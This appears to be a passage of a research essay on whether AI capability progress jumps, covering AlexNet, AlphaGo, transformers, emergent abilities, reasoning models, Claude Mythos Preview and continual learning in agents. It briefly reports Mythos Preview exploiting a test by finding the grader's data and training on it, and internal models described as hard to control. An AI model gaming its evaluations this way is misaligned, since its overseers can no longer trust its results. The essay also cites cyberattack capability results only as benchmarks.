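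Progress also sped up after AlexNet. The error rate had fallen by about 9% in the year before it, and fell by about 40% a year in the three years after. By 2015 the winning error rate was 3.6%, lower than the 5.1% that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* gives for the better of two people who tried the task.

### Playing Go

In Go, a difference of one amateur grade is worth roughly one handicap stone, a free move for the weaker player. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses handicaps to put programs on a single scale. In 1997 the leading program won two of three games against strong young players who each gave it 11 stones, which puts it at about 6 kyu. By around 2011 the best programs were close to the strongest amateurs, at about 6 dan, which is 11 grades higher.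 They stayed near that level until 2015.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional in October 2015 and the champion Lee Sedol, by four games to one, in March 2016. A top professional counts as 9 dan on this scale, so AlphaGo gained at least three grades almost at once, or nearly four years of progress at the earlier pace of about 0.8 grades a year. But programs had hardly improved in the previous four years, so AlphaGo was roughly where the long-run trend would have put it. One programmer who extrapolated that trend in 2011 predicted superhuman Go within four years, and was off by about a year. AI Impacts doesn't count catching up with a trend as a jump. However, the scale ends with the best humans, so it wouldn't show any strength beyond theirs.

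AlphaGo also had far more hardware than its rivals. In its October 2015 match, it ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, while programs at an event eleven months earlier ran on two-core laptops. Part of the jump that seemed to come from a new method therefore came from greater spending on hardware.

An earlier change of method in Go looks more like a change in the rate of progress than a jump. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors barely helped Go programs. In 2006 programmers adopted a new way of searching through possible moves that made good use of extra computing power, and progress resumed.

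Progress in chess AI was smoother. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. It found only one notable smaller jump, in 2008, equal to four years of progress.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Before 2017, most leading language models were recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The most successful kind was the LSTM. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can use every earlier word directly and can process a whole passage in parallel during training.

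Ruthenis's side of the debate cites transformers as a clear break with earlier methods. Critics reply that attention, the main idea behind transformers, had already been helping translation programs for three years. One critic also points to Epoch AI data on the best models' prediction errors, which show no jump when transformers arrive. The slope changes by less than a factor of two, and even that might be an artefact. Another critic thinks the best recent example of a real break is machine translation, where neural networks quickly overtook complicated hand-designed systems from 2014.

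The Epoch AI data come from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They used each model's size, training data and date to estimate how well it predicts text. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They also compared the pace of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the other dates showed little difference. They concluded that this wasn't strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and that their test could have missed a weaker one.

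They also estimated that switching to a transformer was worth 7.2 times as much computation, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. This equals nearly two years of progress in algorithms. But developers were also doubling the computation they used about every six months. Together, the two trends doubled effective computation about every three and a half months, so the same gain equals about ten months of overall progress.

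The transformer's advantage may not be a single multiplier, though. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, they estimate that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017 and 352 times as much at the scale of 2023. On these figures, the transformer mainly increased how much developers gained from extra computation, as the new search method had done in Go.

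The larger numbers are uncertain because none of the models in the experiment had more than 29 million parameters (another name for weights), and a small error in the slope produces a larger error when the trend is extended that far. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023) also found that a modified LSTM could beat a transformer for the same number of operations. But the LSTM ran so slowly on chips that it lost for every amount of chip time tested, so part of the transformer's advantage may be that it suits the hardware.

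If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a weak early version of a method gives only limited warning, because a method whose advantage grows with scale looks only modestly better in a small experiment and might even look worse. Still, the measured changes are much smaller than some scenarios require. The critic who cited the Epoch AI data argued that one new architecture would have to raise the slope about eightfold to do in a year what would otherwise take eight years.

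### Agents that learn by playing

Game-playing programs are the clearest early case of AI that combined agency with learning. AlphaGo began by training on expert human moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself (World Economic Forum, 2017). MuZero, which followed in 2019, also had to learn how each game responded to its moves.

These programs choose their own moves, so they also choose what they learn from. A stronger player produces better games to study, and studying them makes it stronger. Within one game, this loop took AI far past the best humans without any human examples, which supports Herd's view that acting and learning strengthen each other. But the programs had easy practice and a clear result at the end of every game, and few jobs offer either. What a program learned about Go also didn't help it with anything else,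 and it normally stopped learning when its training ended.

Learning efficiency may also have jumped. In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that reportedly learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. MuZero had trained on 200 million, but nobody in the discussion knew how many it would have needed to reach the same score. Yudkowsky wondered whether the real gain was five- or tenfold, and thought a gain that large would count against smooth progress unless researchers had neglected the problem for two years. Research cited by Ho and colleagues found that the best programs' learning efficiency on such tasks doubled every 5 to 18 months. At that pace, a five- to tenfold gain would take between one and five years.

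The move from agents like MuZero to language models was an even bigger change of method. One participant in the debate argues that a radical change of method need not cause a jump, because this one caused no large break in benchmark scores. But that is very weak evidence, since the two kinds of system were hardly ever given the same tests. MuZero couldn't answer questions in English, and early language models weren't judged on Atari games. The same participant's explanation for the lack of a break seems more informative: MuZero's approach wasn't much use for the tasks people cared about. If progress is measured by usefulness, earlier systems had made little of it for language models to jump ahead of.

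### Abilities that appear with scale

Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly when developers make the same kind of model bigger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples from earlier research. On a test of short sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

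In another test, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be the problem. Google's PaLM, with a broadly similar design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance, a result that extrapolating from GPT-3's scores would not have predicted.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer, and that a model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the digits are independent and only a perfect answer counts, its score is

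$$\text{accuracy} = p^5$$

The table shows five models whose accuracy on each digit rises in equal steps.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit right | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Whole answer right | 0.03% | 1% | 8% | 33% | 100% |
| Average wrong digits | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Scoring only whole answers shows almost no ability and then a sudden jump. On a 100-question test, the first model would probably score zero despite having a little ability.

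Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this with four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, the sudden gains became smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer either full marks or none. The 92% is weaker evidence if most of the tests used those rules anyway. But LaMDA's sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers scored the same outputs by the probability the model gave to each option.

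Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring could hide gradual gains. They doubted that this was the whole explanation, because abilities also emerged on tasks where a model only has to pick an option. Strict scoring is sometimes the right measure, since an invoice with one wrong digit is still wrong, but the smooth score is more useful for predicting the change.

Later work found jumps that better scoring doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability models assigned to the right answer. Scores still began to rise only after a model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

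Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that luck explains part of these jumps. They trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, changing only the random starting point among models of the same size, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A developer who trains one model at each size would instead see a sudden jump, at a size that depends partly on chance.

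They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of the model in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on ordinary text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero on MMLU. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. The copies near zero had a small overhang. They couldn't show whatever they knew about the subjects because they had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, a rather trivial skill.

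### Sudden learning during training

Abrupt changes also happen while a single model is training, and the best-studied one is a jump in learning ability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token (a word or part of one) in a passage than the 50th. Most of this ability appeared in one short period early in training, from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because the measure is continuous.

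The cause seems to be two components that work together. If "Mrs Okafor" has appeared in a story, a model that reaches "Mrs" again should predict "Okafor". One component marks each word with the word that came before it. The other searches for a word marked "Mrs" and predicts that word. Neither can do this alone, and a one-layer transformer normally can't combine them. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could do both jobs, one-layer models gained the ability, and deeper models gained it earlier in training.

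This is the clearest case in AI of a missing part causing a jump in learning, but the parts may still have developed gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many such parts improved slowly and their effects added up to a sharp change. The jump also didn't surprise users, because developers normally release a model long after it has passed this stage. A jump during training becomes a jump between releases only if one model finishes training before it and the next finishes after it.

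In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples, does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learns the general rule. Researchers who examined the inner workings of networks trained on clock arithmetic found that the part that computes the rule had been growing steadily while performance on new examples stayed at chance. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found similar hidden progress in small transformers. Some of the warning signs it found there, such as repetitive output, also appeared early in the training of larger language models.

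So far, such signs have been much more useful for explaining jumps than for predicting them. Researchers usually identify the mechanism in a finished model and then look for it in saved earlier versions. With one predictive method, they give small models extra training on a task, measure how much earlier the ability appears, and use the pattern to predict whether a model with up to four times as much computation will have it. Since the computation used for leading models grows about fourfold a year, this could provide about a year's warning, but only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

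### How often new methods jumped

| Change | Measure | Rise in level | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| New search method in Go, 2006 | Playing strength | Unclear | Ended a stall of about six years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Image errors | 3 to 6 years | Much faster |
| AlphaGo, 2015 to 2016 | Playing strength | Nearly 4 years above recent programs, about none above the long trend | Unclear |
| Transformer, 2017 | Text prediction | About 10 months | Less than twofold |
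| EfficientZero, 2021 | Play needed to learn Atari games | 1 to 5 years, if Yudkowsky's guess is right | Unknown |

AlexNet was clearly a jump of more than a year's progress, and AlphaGo and EfficientZero may have been too. None of the five cases was a jump of ten years or more. These are famous cases, so a list of every new method would probably contain a smaller share of jumps.

The biggest jumps were on narrow tasks, while the transformer gave a smaller jump on the broadest measure here. If a new learning method follows this pattern, it might put AI several years ahead on tests of learning from experience but only months ahead on general capability. Its effect on the pace of later progress could matter more than the initial jump. A method that helps models gain more from each extra unit of computation, or from each month of use, may look unremarkable at first.

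## Has AI progress jumped since 2024?

Another change of method began in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Since then, AI has improved about twice as fast as before on most general measures. A few models have been months ahead of the trend, but none has been years ahead on a general measure.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough study of the change. It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index based on several maths tests, and another based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

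The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest is a straight line, which means a constant pace. Another uses separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, which allows both a one-off rise and a change in slope. A third is a line that can bend once, at whatever date fits best. The other five curve upwards, and the steepest reaches infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly, so the researchers tested each curve on later data. For the ECI, they fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and checked how far off the predictions were over the next six months. Then they added one more model, refitted the curves and checked again, until they ran out of models. They repeated the exercise with four versions of the data, and the conclusions held in all of them. One version included only record-setting models,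 and another included every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, with no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

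There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers already knew in 2026 that reasoning models had mattered, so they chose the dividing line with some hindsight. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so progress may have sped up gradually, with no break in 2024. The three measures that accelerated also rely heavily on maths and programming, so they aren't independent evidence.

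### The first reasoning models

Epoch AI later updated the ECI trends with data up to September 2026, and the new figures can be used to separate the one-off rise from the change in slope. On the day o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. The 4.7-point difference equals about nine months of progress at the old pace, close to the ten months gained from the transformer.

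Comparing pairs of related models gives a similar result. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its reasoning model R1 by training its V3 model further. V3 scored 133.1, and R1, released 25 days later, scored 139.7. Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model in July 2025, and the reasoning version scored 5.7 points higher. Each gap equals about a year of progress at the old pace. But Google's first reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash gained only one point, so the benefit depended on how well developers used the method.

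By November 2026, the reasoning line was about 22 points above where the old line would have been. About 5 of those points came from the initial rise and 17 from the faster pace since then.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the change differently. It found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in the time horizon by 40% in October 2024. April is five months before anyone could use a reasoning model, which might suggest another cause, but the fitting method could also explain the early date. A fit that forces two lines to meet puts the change where they cross, and if the level also jumped, they cross too early. The lines in Epoch AI's newer analysis cross in February 2024.

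Progress has been steady within the reasoning era. Thirteen models set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, and none was more than about six weeks ahead of the trend line or eight weeks behind it.

### The time horizon since 2024

METR's time horizon has also grown faster since 2024, though the pace is less certain. In METR's Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time is 196 days over the whole period since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. The faster rate amounts to growth of about 17-fold a year, compared with less than fourfold at the long-run rate.

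Part of the apparent speed-up comes from a change in the test tasks. On METR's older task suite, the time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, a 26-fold gain. On the new suite, it rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes between the same two models, a 61-fold gain. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Faisal puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. That is longer than the 89-day figure, but METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, so the difference isn't good evidence that progress slowed.

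None of this shows a single model jumping ahead. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares the year's progress with a faster path Greenblatt had thought possible, in which a big increase in reinforcement learning would have produced eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 had reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt found that the doubling time for these horizons had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, but without any very large jumps.

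### Claude Mythos Preview

The main candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. A third-party summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*, reports that Anthropic described the model as a "striking leap" over its previous best model and didn't make it generally available.

Anthropic tracked its models with its own version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable to Epoch AI's. Anthropic's models had been following a fairly steady line, and Mythos Preview scored above it. To measure the change, Anthropic compared the slope of a line fitted to its earlier models with the slope of one fitted to its later models. The pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 (1.86 times as fast) if the second line starts at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.3 times as fast) if it starts at Claude Opus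 4.6.

This range is so wide because it depends mostly on one model. Suppose a model lands 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year. If the extra points built up over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, the pace roughly doubled. If they built up over the two months since Opus 4.6, it more than tripled. The 5.8-point lead is the same in both cases, so it is a more stable measure than the slope.

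One forum author read the scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, a gain of 8 points in two months. At 15.5 points a year, the expected gain was 2.6 points. The other 5.4 points equal just over four months of progress at that rate. Anthropic later gave a more exact figure in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months.

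The lead would be larger if the model were dated from when Anthropic's staff first had it. They began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If that version was already as capable as the announced one, it was about six and a half months ahead. However, earlier models were presumably also used internally before they were announced, and a fair comparison would date every model from the same stage.

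Anthropic's trend covers only its own models, which were slightly behind the industry at the time. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6 was about two points below the trend for reasoning models. If a point means about the same on both indexes, adding 8 points to the public score for Opus 4.6 puts Mythos Preview three months ahead of the industry. Starting from Opus 4.7 and using Anthropic's more exact figures puts it only three or four weeks ahead. These conversions are rough, but they suggest that a good part of the leap was Anthropic catching up.

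Mythos Preview's lead was larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack, succeeding in at least one of ten attempts. According to *How good is Mythos?*, some of the other evidence is compatible with the model being anywhere from exactly on trend to several months ahead.

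A model can suddenly become the first to complete a long attack after only a small improvement at each step. If it gets each of the 32 steps right 90% of the time, it has about a 29% chance of completing the attack at least once in ten attempts. At 95% per step, the chance is 88%.

### Did the faster pace last?

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models of the time had given them little help. Anthropic kept the details of the advance secret, but it sounds like a discontinuity in the strict sense, caused by a particular discovery. It could also have been the start of a slope change, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue.

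Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement and was only one point above the old trend line. This is weaker evidence of a return to trend than it seems, because Opus 4.7 wasn't Anthropic's best model. Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new and larger class, so the advance may not have reached the Opus models yet.

Later flagship models are a better test. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR had too few hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's ability, but judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released the same day as Mythos 5, scored 162.5 on the public ECI, close to the 162.0 predicted by the trend. So Mythos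 Preview seems to have had a one-off lead of a few months, which the rest of the industry soon closed.

### Two later candidates

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI when it came out on 9 November, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. The trend that Epoch AI fitted before Astra predicted about 168 for 9 November, with a 90% chance that the next record would fall between 164 and 174. Fable 5.2's score was at the top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend.

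The lead is probably smaller than that because the scale has shifted. Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method in November, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. The new method gives a range of plausible scores for each model, which allows direct comparisons (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). For example, Epoch AI can now give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

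Individual scores have drifted further. Astra's score was 166 in an earlier analysis (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*) and later rose to 169. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 164 to 166 by late October, before Epoch AI announced the new method. If the whole trend line has risen by two or three points since September, Fable 5.2's lead falls to about three months. Bogaart and her colleagues also point out that Fable 5.2 is only one data point.

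The most surprising result comes from a narrower test, in which Astra had to answer straight away, without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its 50% time horizon on these tasks at 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra was more than a year ahead of that forecast even at the lowest estimate, and about three years ahead at the central one.

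That would meet Greenblatt's threshold for a sudden advance, two years of progress, if the tests measured general capability, but they don't, because models can normally write out their reasoning. Astra also scored close to the maximum, which makes the estimate less certain. The biggest gains came on tasks where each step depends on the last, such as following a chain of look-ups. Older models had to write such steps down, but Astra seems able to do more of them internally.

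### Why did progress speed up?

The most popular explanation is that developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which had used very little computing power before 2024. *METR Time Horizons* uses this to explain a change from threefold to tenfold growth a year. Suppose a developer's total computing power quadruples every year. If the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years, the computing power used for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, that growth falls back to fourfold a year.

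Epoch AI doesn't credit reinforcement learning alone, because within a few months developers had also begun to let models write out their reasoning and to use much more computing power on each answer. Astra improved a great deal without longer written answers, which suggests that they aren't the whole cause.

A faster supply of chips doesn't explain the change very well. The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. If total capacity set the pace, AI progress should have slowed. But it takes time to train new models on new chips, so the 2023 surge could have contributed to progress in 2024 and 2025. Greenblatt suspected that Mythos Preview benefited from a larger or better initial training run, of around 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would be close to the industry's trend, though possibly above Anthropic's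 own.

### Better models or better scores?

Developers might also have improved their models more on benchmarks than on other tasks. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and most benchmarks are checked that way too. WeirdML V2, which developers had less reason to target, is the only measure on which progress didn't speed up.

Models sometimes exploit the way a test is graded. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to build a forecasting program. It found the data the grader would use and trained the program on it. Anthropic discarded such runs, but other cases may be harder to notice.

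Performance on real work also shows less progress than the indexes suggest. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although they had the two highest ECI scores. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

But tuning can't explain everything. Before Mythos Preview was released, outside researchers gave it a machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. The problem was unpublished, so developers couldn't have trained for it. Mythos Preview found four of the insights, which would take an experienced engineer several days to a week, while Opus 4.6 found two. The result shows real progress, but the problem was unusually easy to check, and models were already strong at that kind of work.

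The last possibility is that the acceleration comes from the choice of scale. That couldn't explain a sharp break in September 2024, but if progress followed one of Epoch AI's gentle curves, a different scale might make it look steady. Among the pairs of related models, however, R1 came out within a month of V3 and scored well above it, and no smooth rescaling would turn that gap into an ordinary month's progress.

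Small choices in the analysis matter more when a jump is only a few months. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had raised some recent time horizons by up to a quarter, or about five weeks of progress at the current pace. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, or about five to nine weeks. Counting those failures affects old and new models alike, so it distorts comparisons less. But an apparent lead of a month or two may still be due to the method of analysis.

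### Did agency and learning both rise?

Reasoning and agency have clearly improved, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The two are connected, because a model that reasons well can plan its steps and notice its mistakes. The time horizon also began to grow faster at about the same time as maths scores did. But a model can still lead in one and trail in the other. When Lee compared GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.1, Astra was two points ahead overall and set a record in maths, but was three points behind in software engineering.

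Agents have become much better at some tasks that require many connected decisions. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But in April, Anthropic's staff still listed managing week-long, ambiguous tasks among Mythos Preview's main weaknesses.

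There is less evidence that models have become better at retaining what they learn. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, and the first results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. Models have since made rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, but a model can adapt within one game without retaining what it learned for later tasks.

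Mythos Preview also had trouble with the active checking that Herd describes. An Anthropic employee asked it whether a piece of software would accept two messages in a row from the same user. The model first said yes, with a wrong explanation of some related code, then said no and quoted outdated instructions from memory. It could have tested the question from the start but did so only when the employee asked, and a single try showed that the answer was yes.

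The speed-up since 2024 came from one new way of training that improved models' reasoning, which made them better agents. The models were still frozen after training, so they kept almost nothing from their work. Herd expected a jump from gains in agency and continual learning together, and that combination hasn't happened yet. If continual learning adds as much as Herd expects, its effect should come on top of the current trend.

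### Why a few months can matter

| Model | Measure | Estimated lead over trend |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | ECI | About 9 months, at the old pace |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's version of the ECI | About 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ECI, by rough conversion | 1 to 3 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cybersecurity | About 7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Tasks without written reasoning | 1 to 3 years ahead of a forecast |
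| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | ECI | 3 to 5 months |

None of these comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Ten years of progress at the current pace would be 140 points on the ECI, and only 78 points separate Fable 5.2 from LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in February 2023.

Even the smaller leads have practical effects. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model that arrives seven months early can handle tasks nearly four times as long as people expected.

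According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by about seven months. Software companies can use that time to fix weaknesses before every attacker has an equally good tool. If a closed model jumps seven months ahead and open models keep their usual distance, companies face each threat seven months earlier than planned. Bogaart and her colleagues describe the kind of attack that may follow. In a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

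### Models the public hasn't seen

Gaps between releases can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 14 points a year, and the company normally releases its latest version every three months. Users see gains of 3.5 points at a time. If the company releases nothing for a year, then releases its newest model, they see a 14-point gain all at once. AI Impacts wouldn't call this a discontinuity, because the new model only catches up with the old trend, but anyone who had relaxed during the year without releases would still be unprepared.

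Something like this happened on a smaller scale in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, with an ECI score of 157.7. Twelve days later it released Fable 5, which scored 162.5. People who used only Anthropic's public models got four months of progress in those twelve days. But the industry record rose by less than a point, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.7 in April.

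Shorter delays between building and releasing models cannot be the main cause of the acceleration that began in 2024. The faster pace has added about 17 points to the ECI, which would have taken more than two and a half years at the old rate. For shorter delays to explain this gain, developers would have needed models that far ahead of their public ones in 2024, and would have had to release the backlog gradually since.

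Secrecy can also hide a real jump. Mythos Preview put Anthropic months ahead of its own trend in April, but the public record shows only a series of ordinary gains from different companies. The new kind of AI that Byrnes expects would be even harder to notice if its developers never released it.

The gap between internal and public models may now be growing. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to control in tests. Some employees want to keep future models inside the companies. If that happens, the public ECI and time horizon could level off while internal progress continues, and a forecaster who relied on these measures would expect powerful AI later than it arrives. Evaluators with early access, as METR had to Mythos 5, would be among the few outsiders able to see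 that progress.

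## Can AI agents now learn from their own work?

An agent can learn without any change to its model's weights by taking notes, saving programs and rereading its earlier work. In 2026 agents became very good at learning within a single task, but they are still much worse at carrying what they learned into the next one.

### Where agents keep what they learn

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, groups the ways agents can learn by how long the learning lasts. An agent loses the lessons in its context when the session ends, but it can keep them in an outside store. Changes to the weights alter the model itself. An agent can also rewrite its scaffold or build its own tools.

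An agent can learn most easily in its context, since anything it reads or writes there can affect its next action. All of today's agents learn this way. But the context is limited, and models often get worse at using it as it fills up. When space runs out, the scaffold has to cut or summarise old text, which is how Patel's coding agent lost the reason for its optimisation.

Outside memory is a store of notes that an agent writes in one session and reads in another. Chatbots use it to remember their users, and coding agents read files of project instructions before they start work. Some agents also save skills, which are written procedures for jobs they expect to do again. The agent has to judge what to record and later find the right note. A wrong note can do damage for months. If an agent blames a failed test on an unreliable server and records that, it may ignore a real bug the next time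 the test fails.

An agent can edit its scaffold too, for example by adding a step that makes it test its code before submitting it. Researchers have built agents that edit their own scaffolds, though they have explored only a narrow range of changes. It is also hard to tell whether a change helped. If a new scaffold raises the success rate from 50% to 55%, the agent must try nearly 1,600 tasks with each scaffold to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

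Tools are easier to check, because the agent can run them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, playing an unfamiliar maze game, wrote one program for navigation, others for combat and moving guards, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. An agent can save and reuse such programs, although people still build most of the tools that agents use. A faulty tool can cause errors in many later tasks, and an agent with thousands of tools may pick the wrong one.

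Changing the weights means training the model further on records of its work. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its Composer model on data from users as often as every five hours. That is more often than the daily retraining in Kokotajlo's scenario, though five hours of data probably changes the model only slightly. All users get the new version, so this is a limited form of the pooled learning that Patel describes. The method hasn't spread widely, for two main reasons.

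### Forgetting and the choice of reward

The first reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys an old ability. Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*. An old task requires *a* + *b* = 2, and a new one requires *a* = 3. The model starts with both weights at 1, so it gets the old task right. Training on the new task raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1, because the new task doesn't depend on *b*. The sum is now 4, so the model fails the old task.

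Setting *a* to 3 and *b* to −1 would satisfy both tasks. So the model had room for both abilities, but nothing in the new data favored that solution. Training on a mixture of old and new examples would find it. But a large language model has far too many abilities to rehearse them all after every update. Some researchers instead change only the small part of the model that responds most strongly to the new data, which reduces forgetting.

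The other problem is deciding what to reward. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions over several hours and the result is bad. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and the training method has to spread it over all 500 actions. A person would usually try to work out which step went wrong. Developers could reward something that happens more often, such as a user keeping the agent's code, but then the agent might learn to make only small, safe changes.

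Rewards can also have odd side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model more likely to mention goblins. They also worry that users could deliberately steer a model's learning, and that ordinary use could cause harm. For example, a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations might get worse at protecting patients' privacy.

Whether agents learn from their own work matters for how much warning people get of new abilities, as well as for safety. Companies and governments mostly test a model before release, assuming it will stay the same afterwards. If agents learn a lot during use, their abilities could grow between releases, when fewer people are checking.

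### Learning the rules of a new game

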